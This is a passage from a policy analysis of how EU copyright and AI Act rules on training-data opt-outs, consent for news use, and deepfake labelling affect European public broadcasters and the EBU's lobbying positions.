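The draft covers only training, not search, live answers or data that companies have already collected. Google will also apply the entry to Gemini's live retrieval from the web, according to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026). Microsoft will give websites a separate setting for live answers on each page. Websites that now use two older page tags to keep their content out of Microsoft's AI have until 1 March 2027 to switch. After that date, Microsoft will treat their pages as available for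 live answers by default.

### From opting out to giving permission

While developers were making the opt-out easier to use, the EBU moved towards a different principle. In June 2024 it published a strategic paper on generative AI, presented as a call for cooperation between regulators, developers and media (EBU, 2024). The paper covered the use of data, the display of sources, and the prominence and verification of news. Eric Scherer, who chairs the EBU's News Committee, said it contained "some red lines".

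In May 2025 the EBU published five principles with WAN-IFRA, the World Association of News Publishers. According to the EBU's *Media outlets worldwide join call for AI companies to help protect news* (2025), the first is that developers may use news content in generative AI models and tools only "with the authorization of the originator". The others call for fair recognition of the value of news, visible sources, a plurality of news media and a formal dialogue with technology companies.

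The first principle would reverse the default in Article 4 of the directive, which lets a developer train on a broadcaster's news unless the broadcaster objects. The developer would instead have to get permission first. Because the principle refers to "tools", it also covers chatbots that fetch news live, which the 2021 reply did not discuss.

The principles cover only news, so they leave out the drama, music and entertainment that broadcasters also own. They proposed a joint code of practice with technology companies, not an amendment to the directive. The EBU wrote them with newspaper publishers, who depend more on selling their content, so the wording may go further than the EBU would have gone alone. Still, the EBU put its name to a demand for consent that was absent from its 2023 priorities.

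There is a good case for repairing the opt-out instead of replacing it. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) attributes the opt-out's problems to the lack of an agreed standard and to developers' failure to respect existing tools such as robots.txt. It proposes a common standard and an EU registry of opt-outs. It also suggests a general levy to support openly available information, which would not give individual rights holders a claim to payment.

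Requiring permission would probably suit the largest media companies best, because they have lawyers and archives valuable enough to negotiate over, while a local station may never receive an offer. Bruegel's point about the cost of millions of separate deals is stronger against requiring permission than against requiring disclosure, because only permission would require contacting every owner. Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026), in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, also warn that a rash court ruling could push Europe towards a licensing economy served by non-European multinationals.

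Broadcasters also benefit from the exception when they train their own tools, for instance to transcribe regional dialects. If the law required consent for all training, they would have to find the copyright owners and ask for their permission. The EBU's principle avoids part of this problem by covering only news and generative AI.

The opt-out makes the people who gain least from the training do the work of refusing it. It suits a broadcaster that controls a website and employs someone to maintain robots.txt, but it does little about copies that have spread beyond that site. A common standard would make it easier to refuse future crawling, but it would not solve that problem.

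### Pressure for new legislation

On 10 March 2026, the European Parliament adopted its resolution on copyright and generative AI by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. The non-binding resolution comes close to the EBU's position in some respects. Parliament called current opt-outs "often impractical" and wanted news media to have full control over the use of their content for training. It kept the opt-out for training but asked for a version that works, and it demanded express consent for live retrieval and other uses beyond training.

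Parliament also proposed that the EU Intellectual Property Office manage a list of opt-outs in a few standard machine-readable formats. This resembles the central register that EBU members opposed in 2021, although participation would have to be simple and cheap, and earlier refusals would remain valid. Listing websites rather than every programme would avoid most of the EBU's concerns about cost.

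Parliament made two further requests that would strengthen broadcasters' position. It wanted to bar models from the EU market if their developers had not observed EU copyright law, wherever the training took place. It also wanted courts to presume that a developer who failed to meet its proposed transparency rules had used a protected work, unless the developer proved otherwise.

The Commission opened a consultation on possible new copyright measures on 29 September. It covered AI, live-event piracy, payments to music performers and producers, and scientific research, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). The European Commission's questionnaire, *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment*, has a section on licensing and enforcement for generative AI.

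If the EBU replied by the 3 November deadline, it does not appear to have published its answer. At a United Nations side event in July, it had called for enforceable accountability for the accuracy of AI-generated news. According to Advanced Television, Luis Jiménez of Eurovision News complained there that AI companies were "inserting themselves between newsrooms and audiences". His complaint concerns the answers AI tools give in real time more than the training of their models.

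On 17 November, Germany and ten other member states urged the Commission to propose new legislation protecting copyright, according to Euronews' *Time for action* (2026). Only the Commission can make such a proposal. Germany had resisted binding rules for foundation models in 2023.

### Like Company v Google

On the day the consultation closed, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered an opinion in the first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice. Advocates General advise the judges, who often follow their advice but do not have to. The judges had begun deliberating but had not yet ruled.

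Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, had sued Google over the use of its articles by the chatbot Gemini. The publisher gave the example of a report about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Rijo (2026) recounts in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that Gemini, when asked for a summary, described a pool and gave its measurements, although the article never mentioned one.

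Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the company's articles. He still gave his view that the text and data mining exception generally permits training (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). If the judges agree, the EBU will have an answer to its 2021 question, though not the one most rights holders wanted. Szpunar cautions in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that some of his views on hypothetical points are provisional.

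Szpunar attached two conditions to training, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*. Developers must have lawful access, which rules out using obvious pirate sites or breaking through technical protection, and they must respect opt-outs. He accepted robots.txt as a suitable opt-out signal. A reservation in a website's terms of use might also count if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. Accepting such reservations would help broadcasters that wrote refusals into their terms before they blocked individual crawlers.

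For live answers, Szpunar's opinion distinguishes between the facts in an article and the way it expresses them. A chatbot may retell the facts, but it can infringe the publisher's right if it bypasses a paywall or similar barrier, or if its answer reproduces the article's expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) stressed this risk to Google. But Szpunar thought the dolphin summary probably did not infringe, and his view of training favours developers.

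Public broadcasters would gain less from such a ruling than newspapers would. They usually publish news without a paywall, so they would need another technical barrier against unwanted retrieval. Robots.txt may not qualify, because it does not block access. The case also concerns a right for press publishers, and the directive defines a press publication as a collection made up mainly of written journalism. A broadcaster's news website may fit that definition, but its television bulletins probably do not. In its resolution, Parliament suggests looking at extending related rights to news broadcasters, which would close this gap.

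In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) questions whether publishers have the bargaining power the opinion relies on, and notes that no competition authority has found that they do. A right to refuse is less useful to a broadcaster if refusing means losing its audience to competitors that still appear in the chatbot's answers.

### How far the opt-out works

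The EU has largely met the EBU's 2021 demand as it applies to future crawling of a broadcaster's own website. Robots.txt is cheap and machine-readable, developers have a legal duty to respect opt-outs, and the EU has not created the central register that EBU members opposed. The shared entry should make it simpler to opt out in 2027, if the companies keep their promises.

Broadcasters still have no good way to check whether developers respect their opt-outs. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar refers rights holders to the training-data summaries for this. In August, however, those summaries did not name the websites that developers had crawled. Broadcasters also have little control over old copies of their content and copies on other sites.

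The EBU's newer demand that developers ask permission before using news has not become law. Even Parliament, which supports requiring prior consent for using news in live answers, would keep the opt-out for training.

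## Labels on deepfakes and synthetic content

The labelling rules place some duties on the EBU's own members, unlike the rules on training data and opt-outs, which apply to AI developers. A broadcaster that uses AI to make a deepfake must tell its audience. The EBU supported labels as a defence against disinformation but wanted flexibility in how broadcasters apply them.

### The EBU's requests in 2022 and 2023

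In its September 2022 statement, which dealt mainly with high-risk systems, the EBU raised two practical problems with labels. Many productions use AI for visual effects, so a rigid rule could spoil the programme. Viewers can also start watching midway, which makes it hard to say when their "first interaction or exposure" happens. They would miss a notice in the opening titles, and keeping it on screen throughout would bother other viewers. The EBU did not propose a solution to this second problem. It also asked lawmakers to maintain and clarify the protection of free expression and the arts.

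In October 2023 the EBU backed a duty to tell users about certain AI systems, as a way to fight disinformation. It welcomed the negotiators' efforts to make the duty workable "while protecting the user experience", but didn't suggest any wording.

### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the final Act covers much more than deepfakes. The table is based on the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) and leaves out the exceptions for law enforcement.

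| Paragraph | Duty | Exceptions and lighter rules |
|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Providers must design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI | Cases where this is obvious |
| 50(2) | Providers must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way and make them detectable | Tools that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the material |
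| 50(3) | Deployers must inform people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | None relevant to broadcasters |
| 50(4), deepfakes | Deployers must disclose that AI generated or manipulated the content | Lighter disclosure in evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or similar works |
| 50(4), text | Deployers must disclose AI-written or AI-altered text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Text that has had human review or editorial control and for which someone holds editorial responsibility |

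For all of these duties, Article 50(5) requires that people receive the information clearly, and no later than when they first interact with the system or encounter its output.

A provider's mark is meant to be read by software, while a deployer's label can be seen or heard without special tools. A broadcaster therefore cannot rely on an AI company's mark in a video to serve as its own label. If it makes a deepfake with a video generator it built itself, it has to supply both the mark and the label.

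Under Article 3(60), a deepfake is a picture, sound recording or video that AI has made or altered. It must look or sound like someone or something "existing", which can be a place or an event, and a person would wrongly take it to be authentic or truthful. The definition does not depend on the deployer's intentions, so a producer may make a deepfake without meaning to fool anyone. In a drama, the producer must still disclose the deepfake, but may do so in a way that does not hamper people's enjoyment of the work.

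The Commission applies the labelling duties to deployers outside the EU that foresee an audience there, including those that post deepfakes on the open internet. A non-EU broadcaster such as the BBC could therefore have to label a deepfake on its website.

### Changes since the 2021 proposal

Article 52 of the Commission's 2021 proposal already required users of AI systems to disclose deepfakes. It did not require developers to mark synthetic content, did not cover text, and had no rule on timing. It also waived the disclosure duty entirely where this was necessary for freedom of expression or freedom of the arts and sciences.

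The new marking duty suits broadcasters because AI companies have to do the technical work and newsrooms gain another way to check footage from strangers. The exemption for edited text also suits broadcasters, though it only removes a burden that lawmakers had added since 2021.

Lawmakers clarified the protection for artistic works, as the EBU had asked in 2022, but kept only part of it. A drama producer no longer has to show that leaving out a label is necessary for free expression, but must now include one in some form.

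An AI-written web article can go unlabelled if an editor approves it. This text exemption uses the same reasoning as the EBU's 2022 argument against treating generative tools as high-risk, which was that editors check the results and answer for them. But Article 50 has no such exemption for audio and video, which are most of what broadcasters produce, so a deepfake in the evening news needs a label even if an editor has approved it.

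### The dispute over the draft guidelines

The Commission published draft guidelines on 8 May 2026 and took comments until 3 June, according to the European Commission's *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026). Guidelines are not binding, but national authorities will probably follow them when they enforce the Act. In the draft text, the European Commission (2026) made three choices that worried broadcasters:

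- **Realistic content.** The Commission read "existing" to include people and things that could exist. It argued that the labelling duty could otherwise not fulfil its purpose of reducing impersonation, deception and fraud.
- **Vulnerable viewers.** Deployers had to consider everyone who might see the content, not an average person. The Commission reasoned that children, elderly people and those who know little about AI are easier to mislead.
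- **Late arrivals.** Because people can join a live broadcast after it starts, a broadcaster had to repeat the disclosure later or show it "persistently".

The last passage let broadcasters choose between repeated and permanent labels, but some lawyers read it more strictly. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Labelling requirements under the AI Act* advised that live broadcasts needed continuous disclosure.

On 17 June the EBU and seven private media associations wrote to Virkkunen. Groups representing television, radio and advertising sales houses signed the letter, which the commercial television association ACT (2026) published. They accepted the aim of the guidelines but argued that the Commission had gone beyond the Act. In their view, replacing "existing" with "realistic" would force broadcasters to label content that was plainly fictitious or deceived nobody. They wanted the definition to cover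 only content that posed an actual risk of deception, and to exclude minor changes and technical adjustments.

The signatories also objected that the draft used the most easily misled viewer as its standard for deepfakes, although the Commission uses an average person to decide whether a chatbot is obviously a machine. They argued that Article 50(5) sets a deadline for disclosure but does not require it to be continuous, and that repeated notices would be especially impractical in audio because they interrupt listening.

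The signatories argued more broadly that too many labels would cause "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing warnings they see all the time. Sophia Wistehube, a lawyer at the EBU, said labels would then "lose their meaning exactly where it matters most". The signatories gave no figures for this effect, but noted that the Commission had acknowledged the risk in its draft. They also feared that viewers would trust professional media less if programmes constantly carried AI warnings.

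Broad labelling also had supporters, including organisations of authors and performers that had opposed wide exemptions for art and free expression in 2023. Performers have an interest in labelling because a producer can now copy a voice or face instead of hiring its owner. In its reply to the draft, the think tank interface called disclosure a useful first step but insufficient protection against the ways AI can influence people. Its reply supports doing more than labelling, but gives little support to either side on how many labels broadcasters should show.

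The wording of the Act favours the broadcasters on only one of their three legal objections, the one about the word "existing" in the definition of a deepfake. That word does not cover a person who merely could exist, so the Commission has to rely on the law's purpose to extend it. The wording goes against the broadcasters on the other two. The definition refers to how content would appear to "a person", not to an average person, and Article 50(5) requires disclosure to the people concerned at their first exposure, which includes viewers who join late.

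### What the Commission changed

The European Commission issued the final guidelines on 20 July, about a month after the letter. It accepted some of the broadcasters' requests in full or in part.

| Request | Draft of May | Final text of July | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop "realistic" as a test | Covers what can exist or could have existed | Covers what can "plausibly" exist or could have existed | Rejected |
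| Exclude fictitious content that deceives nobody | Excludes clearly unrealistic content | Also excludes content that its foreseeable audience does not expect to be authentic | Largely accepted |
| Judge by an average viewer | Deployers consider the whole possible audience, including vulnerable people | Same approach, limited to the audience the deployer can reasonably foresee | Mostly rejected |
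| Exclude minor changes to content | Excludes minor technical changes | Also excludes insignificant changes of substance, such as removing a passer-by | Accepted |
| Avoid persistent labels | Later or persistent disclosure in live broadcasts | Later disclosure "where possible" if people may miss the start | Partly accepted |

The second change matters a great deal for drama. The Commission now says that ordinary special effects and AI-generated backgrounds in films are unlikely to make audiences believe something false, so producers should not have to label most of the visual effects that worried the EBU in 2022. AI-generated actors, digital copies of dead performers and de-ageing will probably still count as deepfakes, though evidently fictional works would need only the lighter form of disclosure.

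Makers of factual programmes fared worse. In the draft, the European Commission denied the lighter rules to works with a primarily informative or commercial purpose. In the final text, if a deepfake is both informative and creative, its informative character "should always prevail" and the ordinary label applies. The Commission still says some documentaries may count as evidently creative, but it is unclear which ones would qualify for the lighter rules, since nearly every documentary informs.

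The European Commission does not regard a broadcaster as a deployer if it only transmits AI content that others created. A channel that buys a finished foreign series therefore has no duty under Article 50(4) to label it, although the Commission encourages channels to keep any existing marks and labels.

The deepfake category remains wide after these changes. *Always read the label*, the law firm Reed Smith's commentary on the final text, describes the category as much broader than the everyday meaning of the word. One of the Commission's examples is a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees on the year's results.

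### Three cases

Suppose a documentary includes AI-generated footage of a street in 1943 that looks like archive film. The footage would need a label under the broadcasters' own test, because viewers could easily mistake it for a genuine record. It would also need one under the Commission's test, which lists untruthful depictions of events in documentaries among the likely deepfakes, so the two sides disagree less here than the letter suggests.

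If the producer draws the same street as a cartoon, no label is necessary. The Commission also exempts a science presenter who walks through real mountains while an AI-altered background shows the glaciers retreating. The rule is less clear for a history programme that puts real actors in front of a generated ancient city. That background does not count as a deepfake in a feature film, but documentary viewers may expect an accurate reconstruction, so a cautious broadcaster would label it.

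A radio station might use a clone of its regular newsreader's voice to read a bulletin that a journalist has written and checked. Even if every fact in it is correct, listeners would wrongly believe that the newsreader was speaking. The Commission gives a very similar example of a deepfake, a podcast with cloned voices of its presenters and a guest. Calling such audio a deepfake seems right, because listeners rely on familiar voices to recognise a station, and a hoaxer could copy the same voice.

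A synthetic voice that imitates nobody is a harder case. If it sounds human and reads the traffic news, it could be a deepfake under the "realistic" test, but it would not be one under the broadcasters' reading of "existing". Telling listeners that the voice is synthetic would protect them from very little. The broadcasters' warning about useless labels is convincing in this case, especially as radio can't show an icon and every notice takes up airtime.

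The Commission exempts AI voices for fictional characters in audiobooks, games and animation, as long as nobody is deceived about who is narrating. The same reasoning should cover radio drama.

Suppose an election programme opens at eight o'clock with a notice that it contains AI-generated scenes. A viewer who switches on at nine, in the middle of a deepfake of a politician, has missed the notice. The EBU itself described this problem in 2022. The broadcasters are right that a label throughout the evening would be excessive, but their argument that the law sets only a latest moment for disclosure does not help this viewer.

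Showing a label only while the deepfake is on screen would solve most of this problem, because it would inform viewers who tune in late and leave the rest of the programme unlabelled. The final guidelines allow this, since they ask for disclosure at later moments and no longer mention persistent labels. It would not help much if an AI avatar presented the whole programme, because the label would have to stay up or return often.

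### Which duties apply now

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, part of the EU's 2025–26 Digital Omnibus package amending its digital laws, postponed the marking duty for some providers. Tuffarelli and La Porta (2026) explain that the delay covers only generative systems that were on the market before 2 August, whose providers had until 2 December to mark what the systems produce. New systems had to comply from August.

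DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, points out that deployers got no extra time to start labelling. For four months, a broadcaster could have had to label a deepfake made with a tool whose provider did not yet have to mark its output. That gap closed on 2 December, so as of 5 December it is too early to judge how well marking works.

According to the European Commission, deepfakes from before 2 August need no label, so broadcasters do not have to search their archives for them. For text, the date of publication counts, so an article that AI wrote in July and a broadcaster published in September needs a label unless the exemption applies.

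The exemption applies only if an editor or another qualified person has examined the substance of the text and at least checked the facts. A spell-check is not enough, and the exemption no longer applies if AI makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off. The Commission lets media companies rely on their existing editorial procedures. But the Journalism Funders Forum's *Transparency as an Obligation* (2026) finds the threshold for meaningful editorial control vague, and suggests that smaller outlets may now have to put their editorial policies in writing. A public broadcaster with an established newsroom should find the exemption easier to use, except for automated summaries that nobody reads before publication.

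National authorities supervise most broadcasters' compliance, and the maximum fine is the same as for model providers. The EBU has been helping its members prepare. Its event page *Joint session* announces a talk by the Flemish public broadcaster VRT on how it applies the new rules, and another on disclosure in radio.

### The code on marking and labelling

On 10 June 2026 the European Commission published a code of practice on marking and labelling, separate from the one for general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted it, and signing is voluntary. The Commission has approved the code as a way for companies to show that they comply with the marking and labelling duties. Companies that do not sign must show this by other means.

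Providers that sign the code promise to mark their output, make the marks as hard to remove as they can, and offer a tool that detects them. Munch (2026) explains in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that they must also test their methods before they put a system on the market. Detection tools from different companies do not have to work together until 2 February 2027, according to DLA Piper.

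Deployers promise to use an icon or label that people notice under normal conditions. They can use the EU's free icons or an equivalent. Philip Lee, an Irish law firm, describes one icon for content that AI made entirely and another for human-made content that AI partly changed. A real photograph with a politician's face spliced in, for example, needs the second icon.

The rules on where labels must appear became lighter during drafting, at least for recorded video. The first draft called for a persistent icon on both live and recorded deepfake videos, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's New AI Code of Practice Means for Labeling Deepfakes*. Dignited's *EU AI Act Now Requires Visible Labels on Deepfakes and AI-Generated Content* reports that the final version requires a video's label to appear at the start and again after any advertising break. This rule is of little help to a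 public channel without advertising, which still has to consider viewers who tune in late.

The code requires signatories to give a spoken notice at the start of audio content and to repeat it during live or long programmes. A week after the code was published, the EBU and its partners called this kind of repetition impractical for radio.

By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, 219 of them for the deployers' section, according to the European Commission (2026). The signatories include OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and several Lithuanian and Greek news sites, but apparently no EBU member. Public broadcasters have less reason to sign than most companies do. They can claim the text exemption with their existing editorial procedures, and not signing spares them from committing to fixed rules on where and how often to show a label. However, they may have to explain their own methods to regulators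 in more detail.

### How much flexibility broadcasters got

The EU has given the EBU most of what it wanted on labels. The Act requires disclosure of deepfakes, which the EBU supported. Editors can publish AI-assisted text without a label if they take proper responsibility for it, and drama producers can use ordinary visual effects freely. Broadcasters have less room than they wanted mainly in factual programmes and radio, because of the wide definition of a deepfake, the priority given to informative content and the repeated spoken notices.

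The EBU's influence is easier to argue for on labels than on training data. In the June letter, the EBU and seven other associations asked the Commission to exclude minor changes to content as well as technical ones, and to drop persistent labels. Within five weeks, the Commission had changed both passages in that direction. The EBU does not deserve sole credit, since it had co-signatories and other respondents may have asked for the same changes. The lighter rules for artistic works are poor evidence of its influence, because the 2021 proposal already contained a broader exception.
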